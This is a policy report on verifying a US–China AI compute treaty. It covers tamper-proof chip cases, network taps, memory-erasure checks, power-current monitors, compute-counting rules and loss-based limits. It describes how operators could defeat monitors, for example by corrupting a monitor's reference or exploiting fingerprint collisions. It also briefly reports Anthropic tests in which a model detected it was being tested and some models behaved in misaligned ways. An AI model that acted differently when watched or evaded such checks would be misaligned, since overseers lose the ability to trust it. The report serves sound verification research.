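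Chip makers can fix many firmware flaws with an update, but they usually can't fix flaws in the silicon this way. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. This is another reason to put the treaty's security functions in a separate hardware component.

Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best protective cases available today, but they don't know how much effort each attack would take. For a compute limit, that effort matters more than whether an attack is possible. If a specialist needed a week to open each case without leaving a trace, 80,000 chips would take more than 1,500 years of work, while 100 chips would take about two. A flaw that let someone alter every chip remotely would make this work unnecessary.

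### How much of this rivals could do together

The United States and China should probably go no further on the AI chip itself than publishing research and agreeing on a specification. Joint testing might show both countries' intelligence agencies how to attack chips already in commercial use, and joint design would expose Nvidia's trade secrets and conflict with export controls. A specification could be written without either, and could settle what a certificate must contain, how each side publishes its list of public keys, and who must sign an update.

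The two countries can collaborate more closely on the guarantee processor because it is small, it contains no commercial secrets, and both would want to examine it anyway. Each could build its own version to the common specification, and the two teams could then attack both versions in the same laboratory.

The protective case is the best candidate for joint development, at least on technical grounds. Aarne and Petrie argue that it most needs close collaboration because engineers can mathematically prove much about a processor's logic but little about a physical barrier. But the people who know most about breaking such barriers may work for intelligence agencies and be unwilling to share what they know. The two countries should therefore start with a tamper-evident case made from seals and cameras, which would reveal less of that knowledge than one with sensors and a self-destruct mechanism.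 If they went on to manufacture a common case or processor, both would need staff in the factory, and someone other than the manufacturer would have to test the output.

None of this would help unless companies installed the equipment. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part for outsiders to modify is the network card, which connects a group of AI chips to the rest of the data centre. It already handles the traffic a guarantee processor would need access to, and Amazon has been fitting its own cards in Nvidia's systems. But a data centre's performance depends on this card, so they expect changing it to take more help from chip designers or data-centre operators than changing a more peripheral part.

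## Monitoring devices outside the chip

A guarantee processor is small, but both governments would still have to trust a chip that one of them might have altered. Cankaya recommends giving up on electronics that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear researchers tried to build them for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The alternative is to trust none of the AI chips, guard the building they are in, and record what goes in and out. Each side can do this with its own devices, attached to AI hardware that is already running.

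Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. The taps should be a small part of that cost. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping a data centre's links to the outside world would cost under 0.01% of the centre's upfront cost, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site. Links between machines inside the building carry far more data and are harder to tap.

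### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a Chinese data centre has promised to run only approved models, and an American agency is the verifier. Under Cankaya's draft design, the check on one user's question to a chatbot would go like this:

1. The question arrives over an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to an American tap.
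2. The tap calculates a fingerprint for each group of data packets and sends only the fingerprints to the agency. It does the same for the chatbot's answer on the way out.
3. The Chinese operator stores the packets and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of traffic was.
4. Some time later, the agency picks fingerprints at random and sends its choice back through a link that carries signals in one direction only.
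5. The operator feeds the matching packets into an isolated room in the same data centre. The room holds three sets of computers, one that China trusts, one that the United States trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set confirms that the packets match the fingerprints, then reruns the declared model on the question to see whether it produces the recorded answer.
6. The three sets compare their findings. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both governments receive the same copy.

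The operator commits itself in the second step, before it can know which packets the agency will ask for. The tap does not timestamp its fingerprints, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Each government records the arrival times itself.

A check can fail in three ways. If the operator cannot produce packets that match a fingerprint, the operator has failed outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model or there may have been a technical fault, so somebody has to investigate. If the three sets of computers disagree with each other, no verdict is released, and the disagreement needs an explanation.

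The rerun needs fast chips, but the verifier may distrust the fastest ones. Cankaya proposes putting a small trusted processor in control of an ordinary AI chip. The processor passes the question to the chip but withholds the answer that the operator declared. Without that answer, a sabotaged chip can't fake a match and has to do the calculation.

Exact reruns are hard because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips do billions of such additions and split them up differently depending on the software and how many requests they process together. Cankaya thinks the operator can solve this by recording the model weights, type of chip, software versions, division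 of work between chips and number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the number of requests in each batch changes from moment to moment during inference.

Both sides have to trust only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, so the design needs no mutually trusted chips. It does need guards, cameras and regular inspections, and it does not cover data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

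### Erasing the memory

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* aims to keep the results of an undeclared job from getting out, since the operator would have to explain any traffic that carried them. A tap on the outside links cannot stop the job from running. The enclosure doesn't have to be perfect. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden transmissions below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take about 127 years to send out.

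An undeclared training run could still build up results inside, because the machines must store the model's weights between training steps. If the verifier can make the operator periodically erase everything and reload only declared models, the undeclared run loses its progress.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how the check makes the operator overwrite the memory, since a promise to erase it provides little assurance. The verifier sends a random starting number, from which the operator's machines calculate enough data to fill every part of the memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each reply. A machine that had kept something else in those locations would have to recalculate the missing data and would answer too late.

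The main processor in Amodo's test machine could calculate 40.9 million values a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for a reply. Amodo therefore arranged the calculation so that rebuilding a missing value would take at least 65,536 steps, too many to finish in time. All parts of the memory must be full at the same time, or the operator could move hidden data from one disk to another while the verifier checked the first.

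Amodo estimates that erasing one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. It scaled both figures up from tests on smaller hardware. A 43-minute erasure once a day would take up 3% of the operator's computing time, which a government might accept, but a 24-hour erasure once a week would take up 14%. Erasing the disks is slow because they cannot sustain their advertised speed. In Amodo's test, a drive rated at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 170. Amodo wants to examine the option of keeping the disks away from the computing trays, so that the frequent erasures could skip them.

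Some memory will not be erased, because the machine needs a little software to carry out the erasure. Amodo hopes to keep the remainder below one gibibyte, slightly more than a gigabyte. A small model would fit in that space, but the weights of a frontier model take up hundreds of gigabytes.

### A data centre that both sides verify

The isolated room in Cankaya's design would pose a security risk to the prover, because computers built by a rival government would handle customers' conversations and the weights of commercial models there. A leak of a few kilobits a second from the main data centre would be tolerable, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits from the isolated room could matter.

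In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, a facility that both sides would check before relying on it for sensitive verification work. This would let inspectors concentrate on one site. Cankaya thinks an evaluation room might need as few as three racks of servers, which guards could watch far more closely than a hundred thousand chips. But if every monitored data centre had such a room, the parties would have many places to guard, and each could leak information.

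A drawback of a shared site is that the prover has to send its data there. Cankaya's default is to keep the evaluation inside each facility so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form, but the draft leaves open whether to use many local rooms or fewer shared ones. American companies would probably accept a room in their own building more readily than sending samples of their traffic to a site where Chinese officials had helped install the locks.

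The two governments would also have to decide what "verified" means for the processors. If it means that both trust the same chips, they would again have to inspect chips under microscopes and search for backdoors, though for a few racks rather than millions of devices. If they instead filled the building with separate machines and compared the answers, as Cankaya suggests for the local rooms, they would need to agree only on the building, the cabling and the rules of access. That looks considerably easier, and two governments could reasonably do it together.

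### Amodo's pilot

Amodo Design is combining taps and recomputation in a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. It was still building the pilot when it described the project, some time after the open letter of July 2026. The pilot uses a method called DiFR to test statistically whether the declared model produced the output, rather than requiring an identical rerun. Small rounding differences are therefore less of a problem, but the operator has slightly more freedom than an exact match would allow.

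Amodo Design has published results on several of the parts, including the erasure tests. *Network Traffic Hashing* reports on whether an ordinary server could fingerprint the traffic on a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. The server could keep up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, which are more typical, but not if every packet were as small as the network standard permits, which would mean about 595 million packets a second. A server for every link would also take up a lot of space, and links four times as fast are already coming into use.

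The engineers also worked out how long each fingerprint has to be. If there are N possible fingerprints, the expected number of packets before two different ones share a fingerprint by chance is about

√(πN ÷ 2)

With 64-bit fingerprints, N is 2⁶⁴ and the first coincidence comes after about 5.4 billion packets, or nine seconds at the highest packet rate. With 128 bits, it would take more than a thousand years. An operator could exploit frequent coincidences by claiming that one packet was another, so Amodo rules out 64 bits.

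These results raise a further difficulty for a system between rivals. The two methods that kept up with 1,500-byte packets, SipHash and AES-GMAC, are designed to use a secret key. Amodo points out that the key could help an American verifier, because nobody without it could forge a fingerprint. But in Cankaya's design, the Chinese operator also needs the key, because it has to recalculate every fingerprint to make sure the tap is sending nothing else. BLAKE3, which needs no secret key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. The two sides could use faster hardware or find a way to reveal keys later, but they would have to settle this before either built a tap.

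A working rack would show that the parts fit together, but not how well they resist a hostile operator or whether they work across a whole data centre. The purpose of Lucid Computing's test site is to test how well they resist a hostile operator.

### Recognising declared work by its current

Power monitoring is less intrusive than a tap, because an ammeter doesn't reveal anything a user typed. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, tested how much a verifier could learn from the current alone. Kimpson clamped a probe around a supply cable of one H200 hosted by Amodo and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip spent some of that time idle, some training and some running a small language model with 168 million parameters.

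Earlier studies mostly trained a classifier on examples of permitted and forbidden work. For instance, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. Kimpson reports that the classifier was 98% accurate. The method needs no extra equipment and does not measurably slow the chip. But the readings come from the operator's own hardware, so a rival government would have to trust that hardware, or at least its sensors.

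Kimpson's probe belongs to the verifier, and its model was fitted only to permitted work. Kimpson used one part of the recordings of this work to teach the model what reading prompts, generating text and idling look like. The model then scored each five-second stretch of current by how unusual it was. Kimpson used the other part of the recordings to set a threshold that 95% of the stretches in it scored below. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches scored above the threshold.

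Under these conditions, the model flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways that the model had never been given examples of. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes among declared work. The monitor detected all 188 of the complete episodes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

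The monitor also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only 28.5 minutes, or 0.475 hours, without an alarm. Even if the true rate were 6.3 false alarms an hour, a quiet period that long would still happen about 5% of the time:

e^(−6.3 × 0.475) ≈ 0.05

The alarm rate on the idle chip would also be too high for a large site. At one alarm per chip every 8.35 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,200 alarms an hour. A verifier would need to combine readings, or require much more evidence before sending anyone to investigate.

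An alarm means only that the chip's current did not resemble declared work. When the chip ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. With taps in place, the inquiry could begin by rerunning the traffic from during the alarm.

The reference is the weak point because the verifier has to record it on the operator's own chip. Kimpson changed the reference in several ways and ran the test day again.

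| What the reference contained | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| All the declared work | Detected all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation only | An alarm was already on for 164 of the 188 | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation to fit the model, with idle time added when setting the threshold | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |

When Kimpson left out idle time entirely, the monitor was useless, but the constant alarms made that obvious. The other mistake is more dangerous. The model was built without data from idle chips and gave them very high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Training had scored only slightly above the original threshold, between about 0.66 and 0.71 on the original model. With the altered reference, hidden training no longer stood out, and the verifier got no warning.

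Deliberately corrupting the reference has the same result. If the operator secretly runs training while the verifier is recording the reference, the model may learn to treat training as normal, or the threshold may end up too high to detect it. In Kimpson's tests, the monitor then missed hidden training and raised no alarms during declared work. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording and be sure that nothing else is running. It can't confirm this from the current alone, but taps and memory erasures might help.

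Kimpson also recommends periodically running known training to see whether the monitor catches it. Ordinary training would have exposed the silent monitor in the table, which flagged only 0.17% of such training. But it won't expose every corrupted reference, so the known examples have to resemble what a cheater might do. The reference recordings should also span several days. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

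All these results come from one chip and one very small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor. Kimpson measured the 99.9% figure on recordings made while developing the method, so only the test-day results are a fresh trial. A commercial data centre runs many models under constantly changing loads. The reference would have to include them all, and Kimpson did not test how large it would become.

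### Inference only, or training as well

The outside devices suit inference much better than training. A chatbot's servers exchange text with the outside world, while the chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of numerical data with each other. Cankaya would draw the monitored boundary around a few hundred chips for inference. For training, it would have to enclose more of the cluster, perhaps all of it, or the verifier would have to sample very fast internal links.

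Some researchers would therefore begin with sites that are allowed to run finished models but not to train new ones. *notes on software based compute usage verification* argues for this on economic grounds. A verifier can easily confirm that a large data centre is switched off, but people may have become attached to their AI assistants, so it would be better to let owners keep running models from an approved list. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes traffic limits as a first phase, before full taps and recomputation. Operators would divide a data centre into small groups of chips and restrict the traffic between each group and the outside. This is meant to make training a model at least ten times the size of today's largest too expensive to be worthwhile.

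Traffic limits are also less intrusive for the host than taps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that the limits depend only on the amount and rate of communication, whereas taps usually collect its content.

An inference-only rule is less certain to hold back a determined government. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judged that existing prototypes would probably be ineffective and called for stricter measures. A later edit to the essay describes those measures as feasible on short notice.

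The rule may also forbid too much. A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations permits every training run below it, but this rule would stop a company from training on monitored chips at all, even to correct or improve its models. Amodo Design would like verifiers to be able to confirm, among other things, that a training run follows agreed code and data. In the discussion under Cankaya's draft, one reader argued that if monitoring made high-performance computing slow and expensive, all serious work, honest or not, would move to unmonitored machines. The reader was referring to the burden of exact reruns, but a ban on training would create a similar incentive.

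Cankaya replied that inference is usually reproducible already, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model as an example. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. To rerun step 50,000, a verifier needs the weights from step 49,999. One copy of a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving a copy after each of 100,000 steps would require 200,000 terabytes. Saving only every hundredth copy would cut that to 2,000 terabytes, but the verifier would then have to rerun up to 100 steps on machines large enough to train the model.

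Cankaya would verify inference first and audit finished models until training verification is ready. The reader objected that cheating is hardest to tell from error in such audits. They also come too late to verify a limit on computation, because a finished model is poor evidence of how many operations were used to train it.

The better choice depends on the agreement. If governments want a complete pause on training, a regime that allows only inference is enough, and it could probably be in place sooner. If they want a ceiling on training, they could confine permitted training to a few declared sites with resident inspectors and allow only inference everywhere else. The difficult methods would then have to work in only perhaps a dozen buildings.

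### What to agree, build and test

Most of the devices described here are simple enough that the United States and China could each build their own without using the other's factories. Kimpson used a commercial current probe and oscilloscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that developing a demonstration tap would cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months. If the two countries shared a production line, each would have to worry that the other had tampered with the devices.

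The two sides do need to agree on technical details. If an American tap fingerprints whole packets and a Chinese one fingerprints only the contents, their records will never match, and both sides may suspect cheating. A common specification would have to state which part of each packet to fingerprint, how much data each fingerprint covers, and which method and keys to use. It would also have to set the time allowed for replies in a memory check and say who may be in the room when the verifier records a reference. None of these decisions requires either side to reveal a chip design.

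Joint testing can show how the devices behave on the other country's hardware, which a specification can't. Kimpson's model was trained on the current of one Nvidia chip, but a Chinese data centre might be full of Huawei chips. American engineers would need access to some of those chips to find out whether the method works on them and how often it gives false alarms. Kimpson has put the recordings and analysis code online, so a Chinese laboratory could check the original results and then repeat the experiment on its own chip.

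## Agreeing how to count training compute

Taps and power meters can help show what a data centre's chips did, but a limit on training also needs a rule for turning that record into a number of operations. Two honest companies could train identical models and report totals on opposite sides of the limit because they counted different things.

### Two ways to reach a total

One method starts from the model. A model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (another name for a weight) to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. So

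operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The other method starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform per second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed the training run achieves. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit format. At 40% utilization, 25,000 H100s would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach a total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 42 days. If the accountant assumed 45% utilization instead, the total for the same 42 days would be 4.05 × 10²⁵.

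Even a perfect measurement of the hardware might not match the first formula. To save memory, engineers often have the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per parameter per token, which would raise the total to 4.8 × 10²⁵. The chips do this extra work, but it adds nothing to what the model learns. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that leaving recomputation out lets developers game the count.

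The two methods are also vulnerable to different lies. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre's compute went to inference and 20% to training, when all of it went to one large training run. The hardware method would then give a fifth of the true total. To understate the total under the first formula, the developer would have to lie about the model's size or the amount of training text. A verifier who had both totals could at least ask why they differed.

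### One model, four totals

Suppose an agreement limits any model to 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and a company trains the model described above. A third of its training text, 5 trillion tokens, is synthetic, meaning that an earlier model of the same size wrote it. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter per token needed for prediction, so producing the synthetic text took 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 0.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The company also spent 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations on runs it abandoned. Training the earlier model might add another 3.6 × 10²⁵ if it took as much compute as training the new one.

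| What the company counts | Total | Limit of 4 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Kept |
| Also writing the synthetic text | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | Kept, with nothing to spare |
| Also the abandoned runs | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | Broken |
| Also training the model that wrote the text | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | Broken |

All four totals describe the same model, and a company could defend any of them in good faith. If a Chinese company reported the first and American officials expected the third, the officials might accuse the company of cheating when it had only read the agreement differently.

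### The disputed choices

Chips work faster when they store numbers less precisely. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips are usually twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, while the new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. Using the 16-bit peak speed to calculate the operations in an 8-bit run on Rubin chips would therefore miss more than three-quarters of them. The parties also have to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one. If it counted half, an 8-bit version of the example run would count as 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

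The count can also depend on the type of arithmetic. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the EU's AI Act, which counts floating-point operations, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, which counted "integer or floating-point operations". Read literally, the EU text would not count training done with integer operations.

Sparse models raise a different problem. Many large models consist of sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters at a time, the first formula would give 4.5 × 10²⁴ with the active parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁵ with all of them. The smaller figure is better because the chips calculate only with the active parameters. In another kind of sparsity, the chips perform the full calculation even though many of the numbers are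 zero. Casper and colleagues would count those operations, since the hardware carries them out and developers often use the technique to improve a model. A rule that counts the operations the chips perform handles both cases.

After the main training run, or pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of selected data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives reasons for leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count. The research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, fine-tuning usually took little compute by comparison, and other companies often fine-tuned a model repeatedly after its release. The paper notes one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

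Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they find a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, at around that level. A company could easily exploit a cut-off like this under a strict limit. In the example, where 15% is 0.54 × 10²⁵, it could add 0.53 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning and report 3.6 × 10²⁵ after using 4.13 × 10²⁵.

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the first formula. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing an answer takes two operations per parameter per token and learning from it takes six, but the model may learn from only some of what it writes. If the example model wrote 5 trillion tokens and learned from a fifth of them, this stage would take 0.64 × 10²⁵ operations. Nearly two-thirds of those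 would come from writing, which resembles inference in an outside device's readings. A company that sorted its records by type of job could leave the writing out of its training total without meaning to deceive anyone.

Distillation offers the largest savings in compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", and the student can be much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Casper and colleagues note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 partly learned. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold, so a student trained with 0.4 × 10²⁵ operations might match a model that would otherwise have needed 4 × 10²⁵.

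Counting the teacher's compute closes that gap but raises the question of double counting. If one teacher trains ten students, a limit on each model should include the teacher's full compute in each student's total, since each student benefits from all of it, but a cap on a country's total training compute should include it only once.

### What existing rules count

Governments already use compute thresholds in domestic law, though for a different purpose. A company that crosses one can continue training but has to take steps such as testing its model or reporting on its safety measures.

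| Rule | Threshold | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | All training, including synthetic data and fine-tuning |
| California's SB 53, in force | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Chinese scholars' draft law, 2024 | "A certain level", with no figure | Compute, parameters or scale of use |

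The EU's wording on synthetic data comes from a recital, the explanatory text that accompanies a law. It covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release, so it is debatable whether abandoned training runs count. A company might argue that they do because its engineers learned from them what to avoid, or that they don't because they contributed nothing to the finished model. In China, the draft that Pistillo and Villalobos cite is a nonbinding proposal from a group of influential legal scholars.

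The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that New York's law uses the same 10²⁶ figure as California's, and that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

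All four totals in the example are above the EU's threshold and below California's, so neither regulator would need to decide which one is right. The counting method would matter much more under a treaty limit, because companies would have a reason to train right up to it.

Published accounting principles are more detailed than the laws, but they conflict. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including compute for abandoned runs and teacher models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal to prevent the development of superintelligence, also counts the teacher's training but excludes discarded trials. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, exclude the teacher's training, while the European Commission's draft guidelines of June 2025 included it.

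Casper and colleagues make two exceptions. Developers would not have to count the compute behind models and data that anyone can download free, or the compute used only for work to reduce risks to society. Because a company might abuse the first exception by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it, they suggest counting the compute behind anything the developer released in roughly the previous six months. This works for one company or a formal partnership, but a government that wanted to cheat could have one company publish the half-finished model and an apparently unrelated one complete it.

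They also recommend a separate cost threshold as a check on the compute figure. That could work within one country, but chips, electricity and engineers have different prices in China and the United States, and a government can subsidise all three. This makes costs harder to compare across borders than the number of operations.

### Disclosures of how companies use their chips

Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026) proposes that companies account for all their compute, instead of adding up the operations used to train one model. Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI development needs such an account, because a company could otherwise break the rules on chips its auditors never see.

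Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure:

1. The company logs every job, with the type of chip, the hours used, the person or account responsible, and the model or code involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an H100.
3. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs by purpose. Anything that helps to make models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer.
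4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with the conversion rates, known errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
5. An independent auditor checks the result.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and about a fifth on serving customers. A government or a group of companies could agree to cap the research share. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year.

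The random descriptions would expose a large misclassification more reliably than a small one. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute were really used for capabilities research, 30 projects drawn in proportion to their compute would include at least one false entry 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. These figures assume the reader recognises a false entry, and Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define.

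They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. They published quickly and are not very confident in any detail, so the figure is best read as a target.

If the 6% error is a share of all the company's compute, disclosures this accurate could support a slowdown across the whole company, but they could not rule out a single forbidden training run. Under a 15% cap, the true share might be 21%, still far below 64%. But if the company had a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 of them, enough to perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations in under three weeks.

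Counting chip-hours avoids some of the earlier disputes because nobody has to measure utilization or decide what an 8-bit operation is worth for each job. Both questions come back, though, when somebody sets the conversion rates between chips. An American and a Chinese accountant would have to agree how many hours on a Huawei chip equal one hour on an H100, and the answer might differ between training and inference.

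The scheme also depends on an auditor who can read the company's logs and interview its staff. OpenAI might give an American accounting firm that access. A Chinese verifier would get much less, and would have to rely more on outside devices or on cryptographic proofs that the compute total is correct.

### Compute or perplexity

The main objection to this effort is that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Two days before the disclosure, EconoTimes had reported Sacks's view that leading models were associated with roughly 10²⁷ operations. The two figures may refer to different models, but they suggest that outsiders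 can badly misjudge compute.

They also make some proposed limits look very generous. Two of the proposals described earlier would set a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, which is at least ten times what most of those models needed. A hidden site also becomes more useful to a cheater as the compute needed falls. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months, and a data centre of that size is close to the smallest that satellites can identify.

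Nesov is less pessimistic than backslashN about what this means for agreements, because the disclosure covers only most of the models and the strongest ones may have used more compute. The important figure is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Another commenter in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

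The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a compute limit would stop being useful, so the parties would have to keep lowering it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. Its own estimate, from more recent models, is a factor of 16 to 60. If a capability takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today, it would take 1.3 × 10²⁵ in a year at the slower rate and 2.5 × 10²⁴ at a factor of 16.

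Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the T tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using this measure to inform shared safety standards. The loss of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the company's own code is 0.761, according to 机器之心, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. Pachocki expects important new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they had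 reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

A limit on loss is attractive because better algorithms lower the loss even when compute stays the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a much better indicator of capability than total training compute, according to 机器之心. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

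Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, because developers measure it on the model as it stands before that stage. 机器之心 gives the comparison for three OpenAI models, with scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is stronger than both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

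Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse, for example by changing the end of pre-training, and still sell an equally good model. His third is that companies would respond to a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models with similar later training, the models with stronger pre-training showed less misaligned behaviour. He calls that evidence preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

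Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one divides the page into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) notes that training data and methods also affect the score. An American and a Chinese laboratory would also have to agree on the test text, including how much of it should be in Chinese.

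Loss may well be the better measure for two companies that want to slow down together, but it has a serious weakness for two governments that expect each other to cheat. The verifier would have to run the unfinished model itself or trust the developer to do so, and the developer could hide a better version. Chips and electricity are much harder to hide than a file, and a count of operations can include reinforcement learning if the parties write the rule that way. The two governments should therefore use compute for the limit they verify, and use loss and capability tests to decide when to lower it.

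### Few secrets, but room for self-interest

A counting standard is a set of arithmetic rules. Both formulas are public, and engineers can argue about distillation or 8-bit numbers using invented models, as in the example above. An American and a Chinese team could check that they understood the standard the same way by each applying it to the logs of an openly published training run and comparing totals. They would not need to discuss how chips are made, and they would learn nothing about how to defeat a sensor.

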